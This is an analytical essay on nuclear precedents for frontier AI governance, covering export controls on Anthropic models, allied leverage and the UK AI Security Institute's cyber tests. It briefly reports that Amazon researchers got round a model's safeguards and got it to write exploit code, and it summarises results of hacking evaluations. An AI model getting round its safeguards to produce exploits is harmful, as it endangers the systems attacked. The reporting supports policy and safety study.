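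ICAN's head, Melissa Parke, claimed more direct effects in December 2026, noting that Britain had opened an inquiry into its nuclear-test veterans a week before the review conference and that France had widened compensation for victims of its tests during it. The timing suggests a connection, but veterans and Polynesians had campaigned for decades, France's compensation law dated from 2010, and neither step affected any warheads.

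The world still has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the president of the UN General Assembly told the conference that he expected the total to grow, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). ICAN estimates that the nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their weapons in 2024. The Arms Control Association is sympathetic to the ban, but its statement to the delegates, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), said the treaty had not put "adequate pressure" on these states. The statement did credit the ban with strengthening the norms against nuclear threats and testing.

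Countries that rely on American weapons for protection have not changed policy either. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign it and joined NATO in 2024. Germany observed the members' meetings in 2022 and 2023 but stayed away in 2025. In 2026 it told the NPT conference that it had to concentrate on strengthening deterrence and defence, according to IALANA (2026), an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear weapons. Japan also stayed away in 2025, although Arms Control Today reported strong pressure at home after a Japanese survivors' group won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. The campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026) describes a debate there about relaxing the long-standing rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country.

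Fear of Russia and China explains most of this, and these governments might have moved further or faster without the ban, so their actions do not prove that it had no effect. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) says the treaty's impact will build gradually, which is plausible but almost impossible to disprove. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that stigma can fade when governments feel threatened.

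The regional zones got legal promises from nuclear powers because their terms were narrow and required little of those powers. The ban would require them to give up weapons they consider vital, and its members have nothing of similar value to offer in return. It would have to work through public opinion, most likely in allied democracies first. In 2017 the Dutch parliament forced its government to attend the treaty talks, but the government did not vote for the result. The first convincing sign of success would be an ally sending American weapons home or withdrawing from nuclear planning because of the ban, which none had done by December 2026.

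## The view that nuclear precedents do not carry over to frontier AI

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons have become common in Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). Sceptics think the two technologies differ in most of the features that shaped nuclear diplomacy. If so, the experience of Britain, Canada or Sweden may be a poor guide for secondary powers today. But several of these differences weaken one route to influence while strengthening another.

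### A general-purpose technology

A nuclear weapon has one main use, whereas the same AI model can write advertisements, help design drugs or help plan an attack. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has a bomb or does not, and that even a crude one changes how others treat it. They argue that AI's strategic value instead rises gradually with its performance, as the combustion engine's did. A paper from OpenAI suggests that the closest precedent may be the early Cold War as a whole, when many powerful technologies arrived together.

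The argument that a country can regain access by building the technology itself is weaker for AI. Britain met Congress's test of "substantial progress" in 1958 without matching American bombs, but a mediocre AI model gives a country no comparable status. Such a model is still useful, which strengthens the case for an independent technology. CANDU did not have to be the world's best reactor to supply Ontario with electricity, and a model some way behind the frontier may be good enough for most businesses.

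A general-purpose technology is also hard to prohibit. Most members of the nuclear ban treaty had already renounced the bomb, but few governments would renounce AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nothing separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones, whereas nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military use. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes that the nuclear line is sharp. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she argues that governments had to negotiate it and that most proliferation crises were arguments about where it lay. India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion of 1974 supports her argument. Governments could therefore negotiate limits on particular uses of AI, but they would find compliance harder to check. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, note that software leaves nothing like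 the tiny traces of bomb material that inspectors can detect.

### Private companies as suppliers

Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, but companies build frontier AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. According to Segal, private US investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

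Commercial sale makes access much easier to get, but also easier to lose. Britain spent twelve years trying to get round the McMahon Act, whereas a ministry in most countries can now buy a subscription to an American model. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes Ukrainian sea drones that lost their connection in 2022 on the way to attack Russian ships. Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate service in the area, and Ukraine could not make him change his mind. Segal thinks AI companies could likewise cut off weaker states during a dispute over tax or regulation. Governments can also restrict what their companies export, so a foreign customer needs the continuing consent of both the company and its government.

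Private ownership makes promises between governments less valuable, because a president cannot simply hand over a company's models as Roosevelt could share the army's research. But a country with many paying customers has some bargaining power over a company, and Britain had no such power over General Groves. Companies also played a part in the nuclear project. Union Minière made the first deal for the Congo's uranium, and Belgium never got a seat on the committees that ran the project. Governments that leave their firms to bargain alone over AI could be excluded in a similar way.

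### Copies and cut-offs

Once an AI company has released a model for download, it cannot get the copies back, and Klyman and Piliero point out that users can cheaply remove the safety limits. Gibbons quotes two critics who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing such a powerful general tool to the public. A company that instead keeps the model on its own computers and sells access to it can cut off a customer the same day.

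Copying undermines safeguards, because inspectors can weigh uranium but cannot count every copy of a model. It also undermines export conditions. Canada could pressure Japan in 1977 because Japan needed more uranium, but someone who has downloaded a model needs no further deliveries to keep using it. For the same reason, copying helps a country that wants autonomy. A downloaded model is rather like the heavy water in a CANDU reactor, which an operator must obtain only once. But its owner still needs compute to run it, and the model will gradually fall behind newer ones.

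Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, base a plan on this possibility. Their example is Japan, a threshold state with a large nuclear industry and stocks of plutonium. They argue that Europe should be able to produce a "good enough" model quickly if it loses access to the best ones. Participating countries would practise adapting downloadable models, share compute and agree in advance on what counts as a crisis. They cite an estimate that a fully independent European system would take a decade and cost $300 billion. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, also considers complete self-sufficiency impossible for most countries, and Brookings advises middle powers not to attempt it.

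The plan could soften a cut-off, but it would not give Europe the influence that threshold states had in the 1960s, since a European reserve model would frighten nobody. The superpowers made concessions to West Germany because they feared a German bomb.

Chips are the main exception to the point about software, because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this gives anyone lasting control. Smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, rival manufacturers can catch up, and better algorithms need less compute. Uranium also looked scarce in 1943 but was plentiful fifteen years later. The June 2026 podcast *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* argues that as AI improves, products from suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, become more valuable, which also gives the United States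 a stronger reason to replace them.

### Months instead of decades

The NPT came ten years after Ireland's first proposal. Chinese AI models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). A treaty that took ten years to negotiate could easily regulate models that nobody used any more. Rapid progress also hurts countries trying to earn access through their own work. British fission bombs still had some value in 1958, six years after the first test, but an AI laboratory six years behind would have little to offer.

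Countries that only want to reach a fixed level of capability are better off, because followers soon match what the leaders can do today. Fast progress also makes it more valuable to prepare early, as seismologists did before the test-ban talks began. Rules about conduct may go out of date more slowly than rules about particular models. Klyman and Piliero give the example of the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limits dangerous manoeuvres but does not restrict which ships a navy may own.

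In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) say that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before attempts at international frameworks. That may be sensible advice for the United States, but a country with no frontier AI company has much less to govern at home.

### No test explosion

In 1949 British and American aircraft collected fallout from the first Soviet bomb on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that anything similar would reveal the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. Governments might recognise it only gradually. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford, likens the danger of AI more to nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than to the immediate effects of a nuclear strike.

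Governments and experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk. Three years later, Gibbons wanted the US government to have more time to prepare for possible harm to millions of people.

Treaties and campaigns to stigmatise a technology are harder to organise without agreement on the danger. The movement for a nuclear ban could call on survivors of Hiroshima, and AI has had no comparable disaster. But uncertainty makes technical expertise more valuable, because governments need someone to tell them what a model can do.

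Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced world leaders they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because several of those involved believed they could not. In 1958, 44 countries abstained on a paragraph proposed by Ireland that only warned of the danger. Disagreement about AI today therefore does not rule out common rules later, though in 1958 everyone at least knew what a nuclear explosion could do.

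### Which conditions still hold

| Route to influence | Condition behind it in the nuclear case | Does it plausibly hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership with the leader | The leader needed help to finish a project | Partly: development has no obvious end, but few states have knowledge the leading companies lack |
| Own capability | A working bomb proved that Britain already knew the main secrets, and both countries feared the Soviet Union | Mostly not: a country would have to keep up with a moving frontier |
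| Scarce materials and skills | The leader needed them urgently and had no quick substitute | Yes for some chip-making equipment, but perhaps not for long |
| Independent technology | A less advanced design met the country's own needs with few imports | Largely, for downloadable models; much less for compute |
| A part in the first rules | Wartime partners had a claim to be consulted | Weakly: other governments have no such shared project behind them |
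| Treaty bargaining | Both superpowers wanted a rule and needed other states' signatures | Doubtful, unless the United States and China come to want the same rule |
| Technical expertise | Explosions sent out signals that any country could measure | Partly: anyone can test a downloadable model, but a closed one requires the company's cooperation |
| Rules made without the leader | Members gave up little, and the regional zones asked little of the nuclear powers | Perhaps for narrow uses, but not for AI as a whole |

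These answers are judgements, and a change in policy or technology could reverse several of them. The condition for an independent technology carries over to AI best. That is not encouraging for anyone who mainly wants influence over the leaders, because CANDU made Canada more independent but did little to change American policy.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed the literature that uses nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English, using terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and then followed up their references. She kept works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. The 43 that remained fell into four areas:

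- the early development of a powerful technology and the first attempts to control it
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within countries.

Her main finding is that many uses of the comparison do not depend on a close similarity. Some authors adapt a nuclear concept. One group turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seizing a decisive lead by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. Others look for warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying that even very strict secrecy would leave a leading AI project little time for safety work before its rivals caught up. The comparison can also make ambitious ideas respectable, since governments once seriously discussed international ownership of atomic plants. Even a poor comparison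 can be informative if it shows that a type of inspection would fail for software.

Hatz's finding is evidence against some critics' assumption that anyone making the comparison wants to copy the IAEA. It gives less support to predictions, because a concept can help people describe a problem without showing that any policy would solve it. Her selection rules also favoured authors who found the comparison useful, since someone who dismissed it briefly would not have qualified. She does discuss several such critics separately.

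The works in the four areas mostly concern rivalry between the leading states, the design of international bodies, and domestic regulators, and none of the areas is about secondary powers. The closest they come to that subject is a criticism, which Hatz repeats, that a club of advanced states controlling AI could deepen global inequality. Ward-Jackson and McBride's proposal for Europe is one of the few attempts to apply nuclear history to states that are not in the lead.

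### Zaidi and Dafoe on the Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, show how much a researcher can learn from one case without assuming that AI is like a bomb. They studied the attempts at international atomic control between 1944 and 1951, and began by listing ways nuclear weapons differ from AI. For example, additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops helping.

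They consider the Baruch Plan to have had more than enough reasons to fail, so that better-informed and better-organised governments would probably have failed too. Two of the obstacles could arise with almost any technology. First, an agreement has to take effect in stages, and each stage helps one side more than the other. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the American plan asked the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Second, inspections thorough enough to reassure one country may expose the other to attack. China might raise either objection to an AI agreement that began with inspections of its data centres.

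Zaidi and Dafoe also found that radical proposals can win official support very quickly, but that some supporters are cynical and the support may not last. Public debate can also rest on a mistake. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let the Soviet Union build a bomb, and scientists had little success explaining that the basic science was already public.

They warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the result. They therefore focus more on how officials formed beliefs and made decisions than on the plan's failure. Most of their evidence is American, and they mention Britain only in passing.

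### A handful of famous cases

The small number of cases is just as much of a problem when comparing routes to influence. If a route had worked in three of four cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for its chance of success would run from about 19% to 99%, even if the cases were independent and typical.

The nuclear cases are neither independent nor typical. The same two superpowers appear in nearly all of them, and Britain and Canada belonged to the same wartime project. Historians have also written more about countries whose efforts led to something notable, such as a treaty or a bomb, than about those that asked for a say and were ignored, so the well-known cases probably make influence look easier to get than it was.

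Knowing a precedent's outcome can also mislead. In 1956, an observer of Britain's efforts could reasonably have concluded that building a bomb does not restore access to American nuclear information, and by 1959 could have concluded the opposite. Sputnik was launched in between, and no study of earlier partnerships would have predicted it.

Despite these problems, nuclear history is a better guide to how countries gain or lose influence than to how often or how quickly they do. Britain gave away its main findings in 1941 and then had less to trade, and the same could happen to any country that shares its knowledge before agreeing on terms. A single case can also refute a general rule, and Belgium's shows that supplying a vital material does not guarantee a say in decisions. But estimating how often suppliers do get a say would take many more cases than nuclear history contains. The twelve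 years between the McMahon Act and the 1958 agreement also do not indicate how long a country that lost access to frontier AI would have to wait to regain it.

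## Can the leading AI state shut out its allies, and what do they hold that it needs?

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and people in allied countries lost access within hours. The order lasted eighteen days. Those who expect a leading power to drop its partners saw a parallel with 1946, when the McMahon Act cut Britain off from American nuclear information. Others saw a short dispute between one company and its government. The episode also bears on a second dispute, over whether allies can use the machines, chips and people they supply for American AI as leverage.

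### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. The company sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that were looking for flaws in important software. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon warned the administration, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

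Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telephoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and then sent a letter. Anthropic could no longer let any foreign national use either model without a licence, whether in London, in California or on its own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality at once, so it turned both models off for everyone. Axios reports that Amodei rang Lutnick back that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick said taking them offline was the goal.

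The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that such a letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Some export specialists doubted that the power applied, because foreign customers use the model over the internet rather than having it shipped to them.

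Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it called the technique narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had done so. If that is right, the order withheld little that foreigners could not get elsewhere, at least where Amazon's discovery was concerned. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but more than 80 security specialists from other companies also urged the government to drop the restrictions.

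### Britain's request for an exemption

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's officials spent the following weekend asking the White House to exempt British users. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this. An administration official told the New York Post, in *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), that exempting any country, even a close ally, would be "completely illogical". Both sources were anonymous, but their accounts agree, and no exemption followed. The official's reasoning fit the order's stated purpose, since a flaw in the safeguards would also be a flaw in Britain.

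Allied leaders raised the matter again at the G7 summit in Évian, France. Rose, Rinke and Payne's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* cites diplomats who said leaders had discussed access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. French President Emmanuel Macron also took up the idea with Amodei and other AI executives, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

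When the government approved some trusted partners on 26 June, it chose only American ones. More than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The European Union was not included. Anthropic had offered it Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

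### Why the order ended

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic made most of the concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It promised American officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, along with staff and compute for joint testing, and agreed to report malicious activity. The government dropped the licence requirement but kept the right to reimpose it (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Allied governments were not part of the agreement, so they conceded nothing and received no promise about future restrictions.

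The best explanation for the timing is that Anthropic satisfied the agencies. In Axios's account, which relies heavily on one American official, the government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency rejected the company's first fixes, and agency heads approved the later ones one by one. The administration also had commercial reasons to settle, since the order conflicted with its programme to sell American AI to allies, as Axios's *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes.

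There is little evidence that allied complaints shortened the order, though they may have made it more embarrassing. The United States refused Britain's one specific request and readmitted Americans first. It then lifted the order for every country at once, which officials had said in mid-June was most likely, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Britain regained access on the same terms as countries that had not lobbied.

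### Eighteen days and twelve years

Only Congress could change the McMahon Act of 1946, so Britain waited almost twelve years for the 1958 agreement. One department imposed and later withdrew the 2026 order by letter. An exclusion of this kind needs no vote, so it is easier both to start and to end than the one in 1946.

In 1946 Britain lost access to knowledge of how to build a weapon, whereas in June 2026 allies lost the use of a product. The 2026 loss was smaller. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which makes reports that hospitals and banks already depended on it doubtful, and Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's models stayed available. But a long exclusion from AI products could leave an ally with less to build on than Britain had, because British scientists came home from Los Alamos with knowledge that no law could take back, while customers learn very little about how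 to make a model from using one. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) makes the more immediate point that frequent blocks would keep British companies that build on American models a step behind.

The closest parallel to 1946 is the treatment of Anthropic's foreign employees. The order barred them from models that some had presumably helped make, much as British scientists at Los Alamos lost access to papers they had just written.

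Americans also lost access in 2026, which is an important reason not to see the order as a policy against allies. The loss of access also made American customers want the order to end. If AI companies learn to check nationality reliably, a later government could cut off only foreigners, and fewer people in Washington would complain. The release of Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations was a small step towards such a cutoff.

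Unequal access also continued without a formal order. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American bodies had it (summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that month. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British minister said in October that the institute would keep its early access after a White House hold.

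The June order proved that the United States can shut out its allies at a few hours' notice, but not that it would keep them out for long. The bleakest view would be much stronger if Washington's own agencies approved a model's safeguards and it still kept allies off the model for many months while Americans used it. The view would be weaker if, in another emergency, the government readmitted allies and Americans together, or if Congress wrote access for named allies into law, as it did for British weapon designers in 1958. Kessler's warning to other companies that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" suggests that a similar case will arise.

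### What plays the part of uranium

No country, including the United States, can build AI entirely alone (Kerry 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). But a country that supplies something useful has bargaining power only if the leader cannot quickly replace the supply, the country's government has the legal power to withhold it, and the country can bear the consequences of doing so. Canada's uranium ore was soon replaceable, and a private company sold the first of Belgium's ore before the Belgian government could ask for anything in return.

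| Input | How hard it is for the United States to replace | Who can withhold it in law | Cost to the supplier of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | Very hard; ASML is the only commercial maker of the most advanced type | The Dutch government, but American export rules also reach ASML | High: lost sales and probable retaliation |
| Korean memory chips | Hard; outside China, the American company Micron is the only other large maker of the fastest type | The South Korean government, with some American reach | Very high: chips are the country's largest export |
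| Taiwanese chip-making | Very hard for some years, though less so as plants open in Arizona | Taiwan's government | Extreme: Taiwan relies on American arms |
| Researchers | Easy one at a time, hard all at once | In practice nobody, since people can change jobs and countries | Low for the person, but a state cannot order it |
| Sites and electricity | Fairly easy; many countries want data centres | The host government | Moderate: lost investment |

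The extreme ultraviolet machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which print the finest patterns on chips, come closest to the position uranium held in 1942. A rival would need years to copy them. But the Netherlands would find it awkward to withhold them from the United States. Chip factories could keep using the machines they already have, at least until they needed parts or repairs. Most American AI chips are made in Taiwan, so an embargo would hit Taiwan, another secondary power, before it hit the United States. ASML also makes the machines' light sources in California, where the US government could block their export. So far the Dutch have used their export controls in line with American policy, keeping the most advanced machines out of China since 2019.

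Taiwan has the opposite problem to Canada. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors, and no other company could take over that work soon. But Taiwan's government counts on American help against an invasion, so it can hardly threaten to stop supplying American companies. TSMC's factories in Arizona will also gradually weaken Taiwan's position, as the new refinery at Tonawanda weakened Canada's in 1943. South Korea, which also relies on American forces for its defence, is in a similar position with high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of chips that feed data to a processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

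Allied researchers resemble the Montreal scientists, who mattered for longer than the ore did, but their governments have little control over them. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, has its headquarters in London, but an American company has owned it since 2014. Foreign staff still protect allies, though nobody planned it, because a lasting ban on foreign nationals using the newest models would shut out many of the people who work on them. An American government that imposed such a ban would have to exempt those employees or accept slower progress.

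Countries that offer cheap power and spare land have less to bargain with. American companies are building data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, but most of the world's new compute is in the United States. A host country gains some leverage once a company has paid for a building it cannot move. But the chips inside go out of date within a few years, and the host needs American permission to replace them with the best ones.

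The record of countries withholding chip inputs is not encouraging. In July 2019, during a political quarrel, Japan tightened its licensing of three chemicals that South Korean chip and display makers bought largely from Japanese companies. The factories kept running while South Korea paid to develop other sources, and Japan ended the restrictions in 2023. A threat to withhold inputs would be stronger if several suppliers made it together. Since the end of 2023, an EU law has allowed the Union to restrict trade, including exports, when another country uses economic pressure to force a policy change. That law would have been difficult to apply to the June order, which was not a demand on Europe and also cut off Americans.

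As far as is publicly known, allies did not try to link supplies to model access in June. In the last week of June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure minerals and other supplies for AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes the contrast but mentions no promise of model access in return. Britain made much the same mistake in 1944, when it dealt with uranium and information in separate agreements. The Europeans may have judged the bargain worthwhile anyway, because they also want supplies that China cannot interrupt.

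Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese citizens lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, even though their countries supply vital inputs. This is only weak evidence that supplying inputs doesn't bring influence, because none of their governments is known to have made any threats. Clearer evidence of influence would be a case where a supplier made a licence or a large investment conditional on access to American models, and the American government first refused and then agreed.

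### Building, importing or specialising

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained that a decision taken abroad had cut off the most advanced AI for everyone in Britain (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). He concluded that the country needs its own "sovereign AI capability". The argument for a national frontier model is that no foreign government could switch it off. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, though few of these aim at the frontier.

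The British figures are tiny beside what American companies spend. The table converts pounds at $1.35.

| | Amount | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol | £225 million | $0.3 billion |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | $0.7 billion |
| A private plan for British AI infrastructure | £1 billion | $1.35 billion |
| An independent European AI system, over ten years (estimate cited by Ward-Jackson and McBride) | | $300 billion |
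| Capital spending by five American companies in 2026 (Brookings forecast) | | More than $700 billion |

At that rate, the five companies spend the equivalent of the whole Sovereign AI Fund in less than nine hours, and about a thousand times the fund in a year. This comparison exaggerates the cost of a single competitive model, because much of the American money goes on serving customers and some of it on things other than AI. Chinese companies are only months behind with a much smaller share of the world's compute. But British ministers have not proposed spending anything close to what the Chinese companies spend.

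The gap in atomic facilities was about as large in early 1943, and Britain still tested a bomb less than ten years later. But an old bomb design stays useful far longer than an old AI model.

Allies could share the cost of a frontier model. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five very large data centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and compared the plan to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Urenco, the European uranium enrichment company, is a better precedent than CERN for a shared frontier model, because its partners created a commercial supplier. But they built their own centrifuges, while a European AI project would probably buy American-designed chips, which the US government could refuse to license. The partners would also have to agree quickly on who ran the project and who could use the model, because a year's delay is a serious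 setback in this field.

Those who favour importing accept that American models will stay ahead and want a firmer right to use them. Macron sought such a right in his talks about trusted partners. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that such partners should take part in the process, so that controls are not simply "imposed" on them. Importing is by far the cheapest option, and it gives businesses the best tools straight away. It also suits an American government that wants to sell AI abroad.

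A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI would not have helped on 12 June. A useful guarantee has to bind the US government as well as the company. It could, for example, require notice before a cut-off or let existing users continue while officials investigate a flaw. Washington is unlikely to give up its emergency powers entirely, but it might accept limits on using them against countries whose security arrangements it trusts. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada suggested a more modest precaution, using several suppliers. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Having several suppliers protects a customer against an order aimed at one company, but not against one that covers all American models.

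Specialising can give a secondary power something to trade, because it can afford to lead in one part of the supply chain even if it cannot afford to compete in all of them. The Netherlands has such a lead through ASML, but the company took decades to build it and did so as a business, not as an instrument of Dutch foreign policy. Governments are poor at guessing which part will be scarce in ten years. They also need to keep control of it once they have it. Britain's most important chip designer, Arm, for example, is mostly owned by a Japanese group.

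Governments can combine these strategies, and A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that they already do. He said they work with American suppliers where they can and plan to "build around what we can't". Cohere sells models to customers who want an alternative to American ones, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but it is a fair description of European policy in June.

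How much a government should spend on each option depends mainly on how long a cut-off it expects. If it expects eighteen days, older American models or a downloadable one are good enough, and a reserve of compute to run them costs far less than a frontier project. Only an expected exclusion of years could justify building at the frontier. Even then, the project would need to show that it could stay within a few months of the American companies through several generations of models, which no developer outside the United States and China has yet done. Importing would prove reliable if an ally obtained a written guarantee and still had access after the next security scare.

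## Can testing expertise or treaties give middle powers a say over frontier AI?

A country that cannot match the American and Chinese companies might still influence AI by becoming expert at testing their models or by helping to write treaties that bind them. Britain has gone furthest with testing. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests the most advanced models, often before their release. Researchers have drafted treaties modelled on nuclear agreements, but in late 2026 the United States was making its rules with its own companies.

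### What AISI tests

AISI studies several dangers and is best known for its work on hacking. In its simpler tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. These test single skills, so AISI also builds ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must link many steps.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Another test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

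Mythos Preview succeeded in three of only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 65%, if the attempts were independent. But no earlier model had finished the range, so even one success was informative. AISI cautioned that the result did not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. But the model was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so the test may have understated its ability.

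AISI has to keep replacing its tests because they soon become too easy, whereas seismologists can use the same formula for an explosion's yield for decades. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI hacking ability doubled every eight months, or grew a little under threefold a year. By February it had shortened the figure to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that rate. AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

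### Who used the results

AISI used the April evaluation to urge British organisations, the most obvious audience, to install security updates and control access to their systems. After the Zero Energy result in December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reports.

Outsiders also used the April evaluation to check Anthropic's account of its model. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison took it as independent support for the company's claims. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that AISI could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models because it had been running the same kinds of test since 2023.

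It is harder to show that the evaluation changed anything in the United States. AISI had early access, so it may have influenced Anthropic privately, but there is no public sign that it altered the release. During the June 2026 export order, American agencies decided when Anthropic's fixes were good enough.

AISI's testing methods have had more influence than its verdicts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that national institutes and independent evaluators abroad, including some in the United States, use its free testing software, Inspect. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. This gives Britain influence over how people measure AI, but no say in what companies do about the measurements.

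### Seventeen days without access

AISI has no legal power to make a company submit a model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the model's release in September 2026 was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kommersant adds that President Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

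The United States could make this request partly because it no longer depended on British testers. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's own testing centre early access to their models.

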